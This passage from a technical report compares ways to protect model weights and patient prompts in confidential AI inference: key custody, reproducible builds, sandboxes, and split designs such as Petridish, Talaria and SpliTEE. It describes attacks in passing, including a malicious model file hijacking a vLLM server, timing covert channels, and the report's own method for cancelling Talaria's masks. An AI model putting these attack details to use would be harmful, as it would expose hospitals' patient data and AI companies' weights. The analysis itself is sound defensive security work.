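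The choice is harder when the KMS is on the hospital's premises, as in NVIDIA's design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if another party hosts the KMS and only software policies protect it, that party can decrypt the weights once it has the encrypted copy. The hospital already has that copy on its disks. The AI company should therefore insist on a KMS that runs in its own enclave or security module, with a policy that the hospital can't edit.

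### Three places for the prompt keys

| Where the key is | Who could read prompts | What a compromised administrator account allows | Engineering cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made inside the TEE | The approved program | Shutting the service down | Moderate: the hospital's software has to check attestation |
| The hospital's account with a cloud KMS | The AI company, as long as it has permission to use the key | At the hospital, giving others use of the key or cutting the AI company off. At the AI company, possibly reading prompts | Low, but losing the key destroys the stored data |
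| The hospital's own hardware | The AI company, as long as it has permission to use the key | At the AI company, the same. At the cloud company, no copy of the master key | High: the hospital has to run the hardware and keep it available |

Cohere uses the first arrangement. According to its *Encryption & Key Management*, each confidential virtual machine generates a key pair at boot and replaces it periodically. One pair therefore serves many requests, although each note can still have its own random key.

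Cohere's machines also share their private keys with other machines that have passed attestation, so that any of them can answer a request. The rule for which machines may join therefore determines which ones receive the keys, replacing a KMS release policy that an intruder could edit. Anyone who could get a malicious machine accepted would still receive the keys.

The other two arrangements are forms of customer-managed encryption. The hospital controls a master key, which the AI company uses to protect the data it stores. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this, and Google Cloud's *Customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)* describes the equivalent for its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Some Anthropic customers can also keep safety logs under their own keys, according to a customer quoted in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

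### What a customer-managed key leaves readable

OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* explains how its version, Enterprise Key Management, works. For a patient note in an ordinary hosted service, the steps are:

1. The hospital sends the note over TLS. OpenAI's servers decrypt it and run the model.
2. OpenAI stores the note under envelope encryption. It generates the data key itself, and the hospital's KMS encrypts that key with the master key, which OpenAI never sees.
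3. When a doctor reopens the conversation, OpenAI asks the hospital's KMS to decrypt the data key, and then decrypts the note.

The master key protects the note only while it is in storage. OpenAI's software handles the note in plaintext before it is stored and can read it again at step 3.

The hospital's KMS can refuse the request at step 3, but it checks only which account sent it. OpenAI instructs customers to give decryption permission to an OpenAI account, such as a named role at AWS. The instructions don't require the program using that account to run in an enclave or to have an approved measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a KMS that decrypts prompts only for an attested enclave. A customer-managed key with the same restriction would protect notes during processing too.

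The hospital can't tell from its KMS log which notes OpenAI has read. OpenAI keeps decrypted data keys in memory for up to an hour to avoid constant requests, so the number of log entries doesn't match the number of messages. These stored keys also let OpenAI continue decrypting for about an hour after the hospital withdraws permission.

Customer-managed keys are still useful against a thief who copies the provider's disks or backups. They also let the hospital end the provider's access to old notes for good, without relying on the provider to delete them. But neither company can recover the data if the hospital loses its key.

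Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* lists further limits. The key protects only data written after it takes effect, and a Claude Platform workspace with a key must retain data. A hospital would therefore have to choose, for each workspace, between controlling the key and having Anthropic retain no data. A June 2026 version of the document also excluded caches and data kept for less than 24 hours. At that time the feature didn't support organisations that had switched on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, though Anthropic planned to add that support.

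Moving the master key to the hospital's own hardware gives the hospital only limited extra protection. Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* describes a service in which Azure sends each encrypted data key to the customer's hardware and gets the decrypted key back. The customer keeps the master key and can disconnect the hardware at any time, but the cloud service still receives the data key and can read whatever that key encrypts.

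Microsoft recommends this arrangement only when a law or contract requires the key to be outside Microsoft's data centres, and says it isn't meant to improve basic security. Microsoft has an interest in saying this because it sells the alternative, but the arrangement does have a drawback, which is that doctors lose access to the stored data if the hospital's hardware fails.

### An independent key-release authority

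Sometimes neither owner accepts the other's KMS. When the servers are in the hospital's basement, the AI company doesn't want the hospital to control the weight key. The hospital may object to a KMS run by the AI company, because the company could withhold the key during a contract dispute and prevent the service from restarting. An outside company could hold the key under a policy that both owners have agreed to.

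In NVIDIA's design, the key-release authority can fill this role, and Fortanix sells such a service to model owners.

Both owners then have to trust the authority, which could approve a malicious build or release the key to an ordinary machine. The AI company can limit the damage by never giving the authority the encrypted weights. The hospital has those weights but not the key, so an attacker would have to break into both the authority and the hospital, or persuade them to cooperate.

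Dividing the authority's work between two companies doesn't necessarily make it safer. In the prototype by Bartock and colleagues, an Intel service examines the attestation and a separate broker releases the key. If the broker accepts whatever Intel's service reports, either a false report or a dishonest broker is enough to release the key in violation of the policy. Two companies check each other only if each examines the evidence itself and the enclave needs both approvals to get the key.

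The hospital doesn't need an outside authority for the notes it sends, because the enclave makes the key that protects them.

### Splitting a key between several people

A company can also prevent any one person from recovering a key alone. Microsoft's Managed HSM produces an encrypted backup of the credentials needed to rebuild the service after a disaster. It splits the key to that backup among several holders using Shamir's secret sharing, and the customer chooses how many holders must take part in a recovery.

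To let any two of three people recover a secret number s, the system picks a random number a and a prime p, and computes

f(x) = s + ax mod p

If s = 7, a = 3 and p = 11, the three people's shares, f(1), f(2) and f(3), are 10, 2 and 5. The first and third people can work out the slope, because (5 − 10) ÷ (3 − 1) is 3 modulo 11, and then s = 10 − 3 = 7. One person alone learns nothing about s, since every possible s has a value of a that produces the same share. Requiring k people instead of two takes a polynomial of degree k − 1.

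Microsoft requires several people to approve recovery of the keys, but an administrator can still change who may use them from day to day. An AI company that requires three executives to restore a backup could still lose its weights through one administrator's account, so changes to the release policy need several approvals too. The Weight Custody Manifest partly meets this need by requiring signatures from both the builder and the custodian.

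### Offline keys, rotation and stolen weights

The KMS is needed only when an enclave has to decrypt the weights, normally when the enclave starts. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline the rest of the time. An attacker who gained permission to decrypt would then have to wait until someone brought the KMS back online.

An offline KMS suits a hospital with one server that rarely restarts. A large service that starts new machines all day would need its KMS online almost all the time. Even at the hospital, a crash at night could leave the doctors without the model until someone at the AI company connected the KMS. An offline KMS also can't renew the permission of running enclaves, so a system that relies on renewals to stop flawed builds needs a separate service to handle the renewals.

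According to OpenAI's *EKM KMS key lifecycle*, rotating the master key (replacing it with a new one) affects only new data, and the old key material still decrypts everything written before. OpenAI also changes its data keys regularly, although its FAQ gives the interval as 24 hours in one place and about 60 minutes in another. A stolen data key would expose only the notes encrypted while it was in use.

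Key rotation helps less with weights, because they stay the same. If an attacker has copied both the encrypted weights and the data key, the AI company can re-encrypt the weights with a new key, but the attacker can still decrypt the old copy with the old key. Rotation helps only if the attacker has either the encrypted weights or the data key, but not both.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic still advise against using one KMS key for too many copies of a model, since a single leak would then expose them all. There is also a limit to how much data a cipher can safely encrypt with one key. Weights are so large that a company could exceed this limit, especially if it encrypts several models with the same key.

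An attacker can also steal the encrypted weights now and wait for a way to decrypt them, such as a later break-in at the KMS or a quantum computer. The exchange that delivers the key may be easier to break than the cipher that protects the weights. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* specifies that the enclave receives its key encrypted with RSA, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. An attacker who had recorded that exchange, and could also break the TLS connection around it, would obtain the key.

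Model weights lose commercial value as better models appear, though a model with dangerous capabilities may stay dangerous. Patient notes can remain sensitive for a lifetime, and a cloud company could record them in encrypted form as easily as it could record weights.

### Which custodian suits which threat model?

A custodian is suitable if the threat model already allows it to read the secret, or if it can neither read the secret nor change the rules for releasing the key. An independent authority can usually change those rules, so it is suitable only if the secret's owner has agreed to trust it.

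| Threat model | Adequate custodian of the weight key | Adequate custodian of the prompt key |
|---|---|---|
| Weights hidden from the cloud only | The AI company's own KMS, or a KMS inside an enclave | None needed beyond ordinary TLS |
| Prompts hidden from the cloud only | Anyone, including the cloud company | The AI company, or the enclave |
| Prompts hidden from the cloud and the model owner | Anyone, including the cloud company | The enclave, or a hospital KMS that releases keys only to builds the hospital has approved |
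| Weights hidden from a customer who runs the machines | The AI company's own KMS, an independent authority, or an attested KMS on the premises whose policy the hospital can't edit | The hospital |
| Every secret hidden from every other party | The AI company's own KMS, an independent authority, or an attested KMS enclave | The enclave, or a hospital KMS that releases keys only to builds the hospital has approved |

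## Who writes and approves the code that sees both secrets?

When the enclave holds the keys to both the weights and the notes, the secrecy of both depends on the program running inside it. The program has to decrypt both to write a discharge letter, and one extra line of code could send either of them elsewhere. Attestation identifies the program but can't show that it is harmless.

The risk depends on who wrote the program. If an AI company wrote it alone, the company could make it copy the notes to the company's servers. A hospital could make it hide pieces of the weights in the discharge letters, which only the hospital can decrypt. A cloud company could take both secrets by making the program write them to memory that the host can read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore say that every party must be able to audit the source code and check that the finished program matches it.

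### A program with no secrets of its own

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that receives the model's architecture and weights separately, as encrypted data. The loader's code therefore reveals nothing valuable, so an AI company has less reason to hide it. The hospital can review the loader once and use it with several models.

The drawback is that the loader's measurement is the same whichever model it loads, so attestation doesn't tell the hospital whether it is getting the model it pays for. Tinfoil (2026), a confidential-computing company, deals with this by putting a hash of the expected weights into the attested program, along with code that checks the weights against it. The hash is the root of a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many pieces into one. For weights in four pieces,

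root = H(H(H(w₁), H(w₂)), H(H(w₃), H(w₄)))

A change to any piece changes the root. The AI company can safely publish the root because nobody can recover the weights from it. But the hospital then has to approve a new measurement for every new model, even if the code is the same.

The loader must also treat the model file purely as data. vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, had a flaw before version 0.8.0 that let a malicious model file run its own code. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, used this flaw to take control of a test server. If the loader had the same flaw, the AI company could deliver hidden code along with the encrypted weights, and the hospital would miss it when reviewing the loader.

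Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect a well-designed loader to need few changes. That may be optimistic, because serving software changes constantly. Shi and colleagues counted 7,500 code changes to vLLM in one year, about 20 a day. A hospital could review only occasional releases and keep the rest off its list of approved builds.

### Who can read the source?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to share the source code. In the first, the AI company and the cloud company own it jointly. The AI company checks that the program doesn't leak the weights, and the cloud company checks that it doesn't leak customers' data. The hospital sees none of the code and has to rely on the cloud company to look after its interests, which is little use if it also wants to hide its notes from the cloud company.

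The second way is to publish the source so that the hospital can read it or pay a specialist to. Reading the code is a lot of work. According to Shi and colleagues, vLLM has 146,000 lines of code and loads 244 software libraries. PyTorch, the machine-learning framework it runs on, has another 2.4 million lines. Even if the AI company publishes its code, the hospital still can't read NVIDIA's closed-source software, which the program needs to use the GPU.

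Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping such third-party content to a minimum. A developer can start from an empty image, add only the libraries that the loader needs, and audit those, which leaves the hospital with fewer libraries to review.

### Does the finished program match the source?

The enclave runs a compiled program, so the hospital needs to know that it came from the source code it has read. A reproducible build lets the hospital check this itself. If S is the source, T the set of build tools and B the build process, the hospital computes

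H(B(S, T))

and compares the result with the measurement in the attestation. This works only if B produces exactly the same bytes on every machine. Ordinary builds often don't, for example because they record the time of the build in the file.

Every stage has to be reproducible: compiling the program, assembling it with its libraries into a container image, and packaging that as an enclave image. Any of the parties can then build the version that runs. If the AI company builds it, the hospital and the cloud company can each build their own copy, compare it with the AI company's image, and discard it. If a hacker tampered with the AI company's build machine, its image wouldn't match the others.

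This wouldn't catch a corrupted tool that everybody uses, since all the copies would contain the same malicious code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that the build utilities for Intel enclaves were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so someone with access to the network could have replaced them with malicious versions. The parties should therefore check the tools as well as the source code.

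If the build isn't reproducible, the hospital can compile the source itself and use a tool such as BinDiff to compare its binary with the AI company's. Somebody then has to decide whether each difference is harmless. This is better than trusting the AI company's build outright, but a small malicious change could be hard to spot among many harmless ones.

A third party could also own the program, maintain it and publish the finished image. Neither the AI company nor the hospital would then have written the code that handles the other's secret. Both would still need evidence that the image matched its source, from a reproducible build or a binary comparison. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that assurances from an open-source community also need checking. If nobody checks them, the company and the hospital would be trusting an outsider instead of each other.

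### How much can outsiders rebuild today?

*OpenPcc* (June 2026) criticises commercial designs on this point. It finds that nobody outside Apple can rebuild Private Cloud Compute from source. Apple publishes the finished images, so outsiders can examine what runs, but it withholds the build process and much of the code. The paper also criticises Google and Anthropic for closed code. The criticism is less fair to Anthropic, because it is based on a design guide, written with Pattern Labs, that doesn't describe a released product.

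The paper's other main criticism is that Apple and Google each run the service and also vouch for the hardware it runs on. The paper is inconsistent about Google, since its comparison table gives Google the top rating for separating these roles. The criticism of Apple is also partly out of date, because Apple now requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for sensitive components.

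OpenPcc's system uses Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, so the companies that vouch for the hardware are different from the one running the service. Its image has no remote login, command line or package manager. In tests with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the median delay before the first token rose by 6.7% compared with the same set-up without protection, and generation slowed by a median of 3.8%. A full attestation took about two seconds, but the client could reuse the result for several minutes.

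The paper rates its design as fully meeting all seven properties it assesses, including reproducible builds, but the prototype doesn't meet them all yet. It starts from an ordinary Debian Linux image that outsiders can't reproduce exactly, has no public log of releases and doesn't hide users' network addresses. Its client also accepts processors with out-of-date firmware. The paper acknowledges the first three gaps and says nobody has yet solved reproducible builds of a whole confidential virtual machine at production scale.

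Cohere says its code is reproducibly built, which would go further than the OpenPcc prototype. But as of September 2026 it had not yet published parts of its serving stack, so outsiders could not rebuild those parts.

An unrelated project, OpenPCC (with PCC in capitals), has almost the same name. It is a standard for private AI services from Confident Security, which also released an open-source implementation. In *Introducing OpenPCC*, Mortensen (2025) treats the software operator, which combines the weights with a serving program, as a separate party from the model owner and the hardware provider. If a separate software operator ran the hospital's service, the hospital and the AI company would both have to check its code.

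### Code that its owner wants to keep secret

The AI company may not want to publish its program, because competitors could copy any methods its engineers have found for serving more customers on each GPU. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the model provider can use a custom model server, and the service is packaged as an encrypted virtual-machine image. Red Hat also describes encrypting the container image that holds the model. Encryption hides the program from the operator, but it also prevents the hospital from reading the code that will handle its notes.

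Confinement can get around this by running the AI company's secret program inside a sandbox, a second program that controls everything going in and out. The hospital reads the sandbox's source code and checks its attestation, but never sees the program inside. The AI company can trust its own program with the weights, and the hospital relies on the sandbox to stop that program from sending out the notes.

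#### Ryoan

Hunt, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Ryoan*, built such a sandbox for Intel's SGX enclaves, which hold a single process. With Ryoan, a request from the hospital would go as follows:

1. The sandbox examines the secret program's machine code and refuses to load it if any instruction could reach outside the program's own memory.
2. The program sets itself up, using files and the network if it needs to. It has not received any patient data yet.
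3. The hospital checks the sandbox's attestation and sends a note. From then on, the program has no access to the network or the disk and can use only files held in memory.
4. The program writes its letter. The sandbox pads or cuts the letter to a length calculated from the length of the note, so that the program can't send a signal by varying the size.
5. The sandbox erases everything the program has changed. The next note starts from a clean copy, so the program can't collect information over several requests.

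Image recognition took 27% longer under Ryoan than on ordinary Linux, while a health-analysis service took 419% longer. The health service processed 20,000 small records that needed only about a millisecond of work each, which was little compared with the overhead of handling each record, including padding its data and resetting the program. A discharge letter takes much longer to generate, so this overhead should matter less. The figures are partly estimates, because the processor features Ryoan needed weren't yet available.

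The program can still leak information through the time it takes. If it can finish after any of n different delays, it can send log₂ n bits to a host that is watching the clock. With eight possible delays,

log₂ 8 = 3 bits

Three bits are enough to identify one of eight diagnoses. The program can leak data this way only once per request, but if the hospital sends the same note many times and the program can generate random numbers, the program could leak a different bit each time and eventually reveal the whole note. Making every request take the same time would stop this leak, but the prototype didn't do that. Ryoan also doesn't prevent hardware leaks, such as the host observing which pages of memory the program uses.

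#### Chiron

*Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) applies the same sandbox to training. A customer supplies private data, and a provider's secret code analyzes it and selects the model's design. The provider must describe the model to a public machine-learning toolkit outside the sandbox. The toolkit generates the training code, so the secret code doesn't produce unchecked machine code. When training ends, Chiron encrypts the model with the customer's key so that the provider can't query it to recover the training data.

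Large jobs need several enclaves that exchange model updates. Chiron sends these at fixed intervals in fixed-size messages, so that the provider's code can't use their timing or size as signals. This reduced accuracy because the enclaves sometimes worked with old updates. In the worst test, with eight enclaves on one machine, accuracy fell from about 88% to 81%, although more frequent exchanges made the drop smaller.

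Training on CIFAR, a set of small images, took 4 to 20% longer with Chiron than without protection, with the fixed intervals switched off. For a larger set, the paper's reported 16% slowdown contradicts its training times, which show Chiron finishing slightly sooner than the unprotected version.

The provider's code can still leak information through the number of training rounds, the total time or a deliberately poor model. Hunt and colleagues estimate that these channels could reveal dozens of bits. Chiron also couldn't use GPUs, because none had a confidential mode in 2018. It was therefore never practical for models of today's size.

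#### GIFT-CC

GIFT-CC, by Shi and colleagues, takes a different approach that confidential GPUs make possible. Most of its serving software never receives plaintext and so cannot leak it.

An attack on vLLM shows why controlling the network isn't enough when several customers share a server. After taking over the server, the attackers changed the part that points the GPU to each user's intermediate results. Two test users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, and both got a reply greeting Alice. The GPU was running its normal code, but the server had directed it to the wrong user's data. A dishonest provider could use the same method to get a hospital's notes in replies to its own account.

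GIFT-CC puts a small program called the monitor inside a confidential virtual machine, where it has sole control of the GPU. The hospital's computer splits a note into tokens and encrypts each one with the hospital's key. The serving software, which runs outside the virtual machine, schedules the work using only these encrypted tokens. It sends the monitor requests to run particular kernels, which are small GPU programs for steps such as multiplying matrices. The monitor decrypts the tokens, tracks which customer owns each region of GPU memory, and rejects any kernel that would mix two customers' data. It encrypts each result with its owner's key before releasing it.

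The researchers analyse each GPU kernel in advance and write a rule for how ownership passes from its inputs to its outputs, because tracking every instruction would be far too slow. For one simple kernel that processes B rows of H numbers, the rule cuts tracking from 7 × B × H operations to 2 × B + 1. With 64 rows of 5,120 numbers, that is a reduction from about 2.3 million operations to 129.

The monitor has 5,600 lines of code, few enough for a specialist to read in full, while vLLM and the software it depends on have 3.6 million. The hospital still has to trust a reduced Linux kernel of about a million lines, NVIDIA's 1.4-million-line driver and a closed NVIDIA library of unknown size.

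On one H100, GIFT-CC reduced throughput by up to 3.2% with vLLM and 6.7% with another serving program, DistServe, compared with unprotected versions. The loss reached 10.7% with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check. Most of the loss came from the GPU's confidential mode. Compared with the same software already running in a TEE, GIFT-CC reduced throughput by at most 2.4%.

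In this design, all encrypted tokens are the same size, which hides the length of each word, but the serving software can still count them and detect when an answer ends. Shi and colleagues exclude side channels and don't check that the answers are correct. Their paper is about protecting users' data, so the AI company would need its own assurance that the monitor doesn't release the weights.

GIFT-CC would let the AI company keep its scheduling software secret, but not necessarily its kernels. The researchers need a kernel's source code to write a reliable rule for it. Without the code, they can only run the kernel on sample inputs and infer what it does, which they admit may miss some data flows. A malicious kernel could run correctly on every sample and copy data only when given a rare input. If the company's most valuable optimisations are in its kernels, someone outside the company still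 has to read that source code.

### What do vendors say about secret code?

Vendors rarely discuss proprietary optimisations directly, but they do address closed code in general. NVIDIA prefers signed software and agreed network limits to routine source reviews, which leaves the hospital relying mainly on its control of the network. Cohere, by contrast, says customers should be able to inspect its own code, but it treats trust in its suppliers' closed components as part of the trust that customers already place in the chip maker.

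Confinement is also available commercially. According to Edgeless Systems' *AI model protection*, the company's Continuum platform runs the inference code in a sandbox inside a confidential virtual machine to stop the code from leaking users' data. The product page doesn't explain what the sandbox does about leaks through the timing or size of answers, which a hospital would need to know before relying on it to confine secret code.

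Newer processors make sandboxes easier to build. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that uses privilege levels in AMD's confidential virtual machines to separate AI agents and the model service from the software that supervises them. Omega also checks each agent's use of outside tools against a policy. But it assumes that a component behaves as expected once validated, so somebody still has to decide whether to approve the component.

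An AI company that won't publish its kernels could let an independent auditor read them, rebuild the image and sign its measurement. The hospital could then accept only images with that signature. The hospital would have to trust the auditor's competence and honesty, but it would not have to rely only on the company's assurances about the code.

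## Can the two secrets be kept in separate enclaves?

When one program holds both secrets, the hospital and the AI company have to agree on its code. Some researchers try to reduce this dependence by splitting the model's work, so that the prompts stay in an enclave the hospital trusts and the AI company keeps all or most of the weights on its own side.

A chip needs both the weights and the data to multiply them, but some of a model's steps don't use the weights, so the hospital's side can do those alone. For the other steps, the hospital's side can add random numbers to its data, let a GPU multiply the disguised data by the weights, and then subtract the effect of the random numbers.

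None of the three designs below gives each secret its own enclave, and all three assume an honest-but-curious model provider. Petridish runs two processes inside one confidential virtual machine. Talaria and SpliTEE each pair a confidential virtual machine with an ordinary GPU.

### Petridish: sharing the attention step

A language model answers in two stages. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt and computes the tables K and V, with one row per token. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, using the tables for each new token. In Petridish, by Li and colleagues, the tables for the hospital's prompt stay in the hospital's own process. A service process shared by all the AI company's customers does most of the decoding.

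1. An open-source program called the Process Controller receives the note from the hospital and the weights from the AI company. It starts a process for each of them and cuts the hospital's process off from the network.
2. The hospital's process runs prefill. It needs the weights for this, so the controller gives it read-only access to them. It computes the prompt's tables, K_in and V_in, and passes the first token of the letter to the service process.
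3. At each layer, the service process computes a query Q for the newest token and sends it to the hospital's process. It also adds that token's rows to its own tables, K_out and V_out, which cover only the letter.
4. The hospital's process returns A_in = softmax(QK_inᵀ)V_in, which it can compute without the weights.
5. The service process computes A_out from its own tables in the same way and merges the two results.
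6. After the last layer, the service process chooses the next token, and the controller sends it to the hospital.

The merged result is

A = (g_in × A_in + g_out × A_out) ÷ (g_in + g_out)

where g_in and g_out measure how strongly the query matches the prompt and the letter in total. Suppose the prompt has two tokens with match strengths 3 and 1 and values 10 and 2, and the letter has one token with strength 4 and value 6. The hospital's process computes A_in = (3 × 10 + 1 × 2) ÷ 4 = 8, and the service process has A_out = 6. Merging them gives (4 × 8 + 4 × 6) ÷ 8 = 7. An ordinary model would get the same number from all three tokens at once, so the split does not change the answer.

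The service process sees A_in at every layer and the finished letter. It must also receive g_in, since the merge requires it, although Li and colleagues leave this number out of their security analysis. They ran no attacks of their own but cite Tan and colleagues, who found that existing methods of reconstructing prompts from answers worked poorly on real-world prompts.

That finding doesn't help the hospital much, because a discharge letter repeats the diagnosis and treatment from the note. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Petridish doesn't hide answers from the model provider, and say that users who need their answers hidden should have a full copy of the model to themselves. Petridish is better suited to tasks where the prompt is sensitive but the answer reveals little, such as checking whether a patient's record meets the criteria for a trial.

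The weights aren't separate either, because the hospital's process can read all of them during prefill. Only the network restriction stops that process from sending them out. Both parties therefore have to trust the controller, the Linux kernel and NVIDIA's driver. In return, the AI company can keep its serving software secret, because that software runs without special privileges and the operating system confines it.

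Li and colleagues also describe a version that gives each user a separate confidential virtual machine, so users no longer have to agree on an operating system. But the cloud company would have to block those machines' outgoing traffic, and the AI company would have to trust it to do so.

The evaluation of Petridish used Llama models with 1 to 34 billion parameters on an H100 in an Azure confidential virtual machine, with up to 32 users. Latency was about one-fifth of what it was when every user had a full copy of the model, but Petridish was still much slower than an ordinary shared service. Most of the delay came from the constant exchange of data between the two processes, which passes through the host's memory and has to be encrypted each time. Switching off the GPU's confidential mode cut total latency by about two-thirds.

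### Talaria: masking what the GPU sees

Talaria, by Huang and colleagues, also hides the answer. The confidential virtual machine turns the prompt into numbers, computes attention, chooses each new token and stores the K and V tables. An ordinary GPU does the multiplications with the large weight matrices.

Let E be a row of d intermediate numbers and W a weight matrix. The virtual machine must obtain EW without revealing E to the GPU.

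1. During setup, the virtual machine picks a random matrix B with m rows, where m is smaller than d. It sends B to the GPU, which returns BW.
2. For each token, the virtual machine picks new secret numbers s, computes a mask M = sB and sends E + M to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns (E + M)W, which equals EW + MW.
4. The virtual machine computes MW as s(BW), subtracts it and has EW.

For example, let E = (3, 5) and B = (2, 1), and let the rows of W be (1, 2) and (3, 1). During setup, the GPU returns BW = (5, 5). If s = 4, the mask is (8, 4), so the GPU receives (11, 9) and returns (38, 31). The virtual machine subtracts 4 × (5, 5) and gets (18, 11), which is EW.

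The AI company's weights have some protection because BW alone doesn't determine W. BW gives fewer equations than W has unknowns, so infinitely many matrices would produce the same BW.

The prompt's protection has a serious gap because the GPU has access to B. In the example, every possible mask is a multiple of (2, 1), so subtracting twice the second number from the first cancels the mask. The GPU can compute 11 − 2 × 9 = −7, which equals 3 − 2 × 5. This reveals a fact about E, even though the GPU doesn't have the mask. In general, the GPU can obtain at least d − m such facts about every row.

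Raising m would hide more of the prompt but reveal more about the weights. If m reached d, the virtual machine could normally calculate W exactly. Huang and colleagues warn in their appendix that masks confined to a publicly known, smaller space would leak information. Their privacy proof assumes that the masks cover the whole space, but the masks in this protocol can't.

Talaria appears to protect prompts and answers very well. Its evaluation used three published attacks and let the attacker train on 80% of each dataset. On patient notes processed by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the strongest attack recovered 98.6% of prompt tokens without protection and 1.5% with Talaria. For answers, the figures were 97.3% and 1.6%. The same attack recovered 98.8% of answer tokens from an earlier version of Li and colleagues' design.

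But none of the three attacks, as Huang and colleagues describe them, starts by cancelling the mask. A provider that wanted the hospital's notes would have good reason to try this, so the low recovery rates are weak evidence that the notes are safe.

The tests covered Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on a server with eight NVIDIA H800 GPUs. The answers were identical to the unprotected model's. With up to 32 clients, Talaria was faster than both the earlier version of Petridish and a full copy per client. Talaria can't combine several customers' prompts during prefill, as an ordinary service does, because each customer has a separate virtual machine.

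The hospital doesn't fully control this virtual machine. In the published version of their paper, Huang and colleagues specify that the cloud provider supplies the machine's software and the hospital verifies it. The software also has to keep the hospital out of the machine, because anyone who collected enough matching pairs of E and EW could calculate W. So the hospital and the provider still need a program that both approve, although it should be much smaller than a complete inference server.

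### SpliTEE: adding noise

*SpliTEE* avoids Talaria's leak by giving the enclave its own copy of the weights. The enclave can then use any random vector as a mask, because it can calculate the mask's effect itself. It calculates this effect in advance, stores it with the mask, and uses each pair only once. While the model is running, the enclave only has to add the mask and subtract the stored effect.

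The enclave again holds both secrets, so the purpose of this split is speed. The design is for a server with a TEE on its CPU but not on its GPU. The enclave, an Intel TDX virtual machine, sends most of the large multiplications to the GPU and does everything else itself.

The masks are random noise, in an amount set by differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an observer can learn about one item of data, here one token. The noise has a standard deviation of

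Δ ÷ ε

where Δ is the most that the data could change if someone replaced one token, and ε is the privacy setting. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

More noise also makes the answers less accurate. Computers round their results, so if the noise is much larger than the data, small rounding errors remain after the enclave subtracts the correction. One large multiplication in each layer stays inside the enclave because it would need so much noise that these errors would ruin the output. The table compares 200-token answers to 100 prompts with the unprotected model's answers.

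| Privacy setting ε | Identical answers | Matching tokens |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.08 on average | 10% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 85% |
| 1 | 84% | 91% |
| 5 | 98% | 99% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Even at the strongest setting, the answers had nearly the same meaning as the originals. Slalom, a 2019 design the researchers adapted for comparison, rounds everything to whole numbers so it can use perfectly random masks. None of its answers were identical to the originals, and only 20% of the tokens matched. Talaria's perfect score may therefore depend on how it represents numbers.

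To test privacy, the researchers trained a language model to reconstruct prompts from the data sent to the GPU. Without noise, its reconstructions scored 70% for overlap with the original tokens. After GPT-5.4 tidied up the text, they scored about 90% for similarity in meaning. With noise at ε = 1, the token overlap was 16%, less than the 21% between unrelated prompts. The attack still failed at ε = 1,000 but succeeded at ε = 2,500.

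The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than ε = 1 suggests, because it covers one token in one multiplication. The total grows with the square root of the number of disclosures. A 100-token prompt that passes through 169 masked multiplications could reach

√(100 × 169) = 130

At that level, the guarantee is almost meaningless. The paper acknowledges that counting every disclosure would require an overwhelming amount of noise, and relies on the failed attacks instead. The large margin before the attack succeeded is encouraging, but the strongest attacker tested combined data from only three points in the first layer, while a real provider could use every layer.

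The tests used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion. For Llama, the split took about 8.4 times as long as an unprotected GPU, while running everything in the TDX machine took 14 times as long. Generating 800 tokens with Qwen took almost 83 seconds entirely inside TDX and at most 36 seconds with the split.

### The cost of protecting the whole model

If the GPU has a confidential mode, the hospital can avoid splitting the model by running all of it inside a confidential virtual machine and a confidential GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured the overhead on Intel CPUs and an NVIDIA H100. Asad and Grunseid measured it on newer Blackwell B200 GPUs. Their company, Confidential.ai, sells confidential computing and so benefits from low overhead figures, but they also report unfavorable ones.

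| Set-up | Throughput lost to protection | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 in TDX, one CPU | About 5 to 10% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B on one H100 | 4 to 8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B on one B200, standard software | 34 to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen2.5-72B on one B200, modified software | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) on four B200s | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
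| The same model on eight B200s | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |

The TDX figure differs from the 14-fold slowdown in *SpliTEE* because the two studies use different baselines. Chrapek and colleagues compare a protected CPU with the same CPU unprotected, while *SpliTEE* compares a protected CPU with a GPU. In *SpliTEE*'s tests, the unprotected CPU was 13 times slower than the GPU, so TDX added only about 8%.

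CPUs work best for models that fit on one processor. When Chrapek and colleagues split a model across two processors, the throughput and latency overheads of TDX rose to between 12 and 24%, partly because the processors encrypt the data passing between them. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was also too slow to meet their target of one token every 200 milliseconds.

The 34 to 39% loss on a B200 comes mainly from the GPU sitting idle during transfers. A server normally starts computing the next token while the last one is still travelling back to the CPU, but in confidential mode the standard software waits for each transfer to finish. Asad and Grunseid removed most of the loss by moving the transfer to a separate thread. A hospital that buys confidential GPUs should therefore ask which software its provider runs on them.

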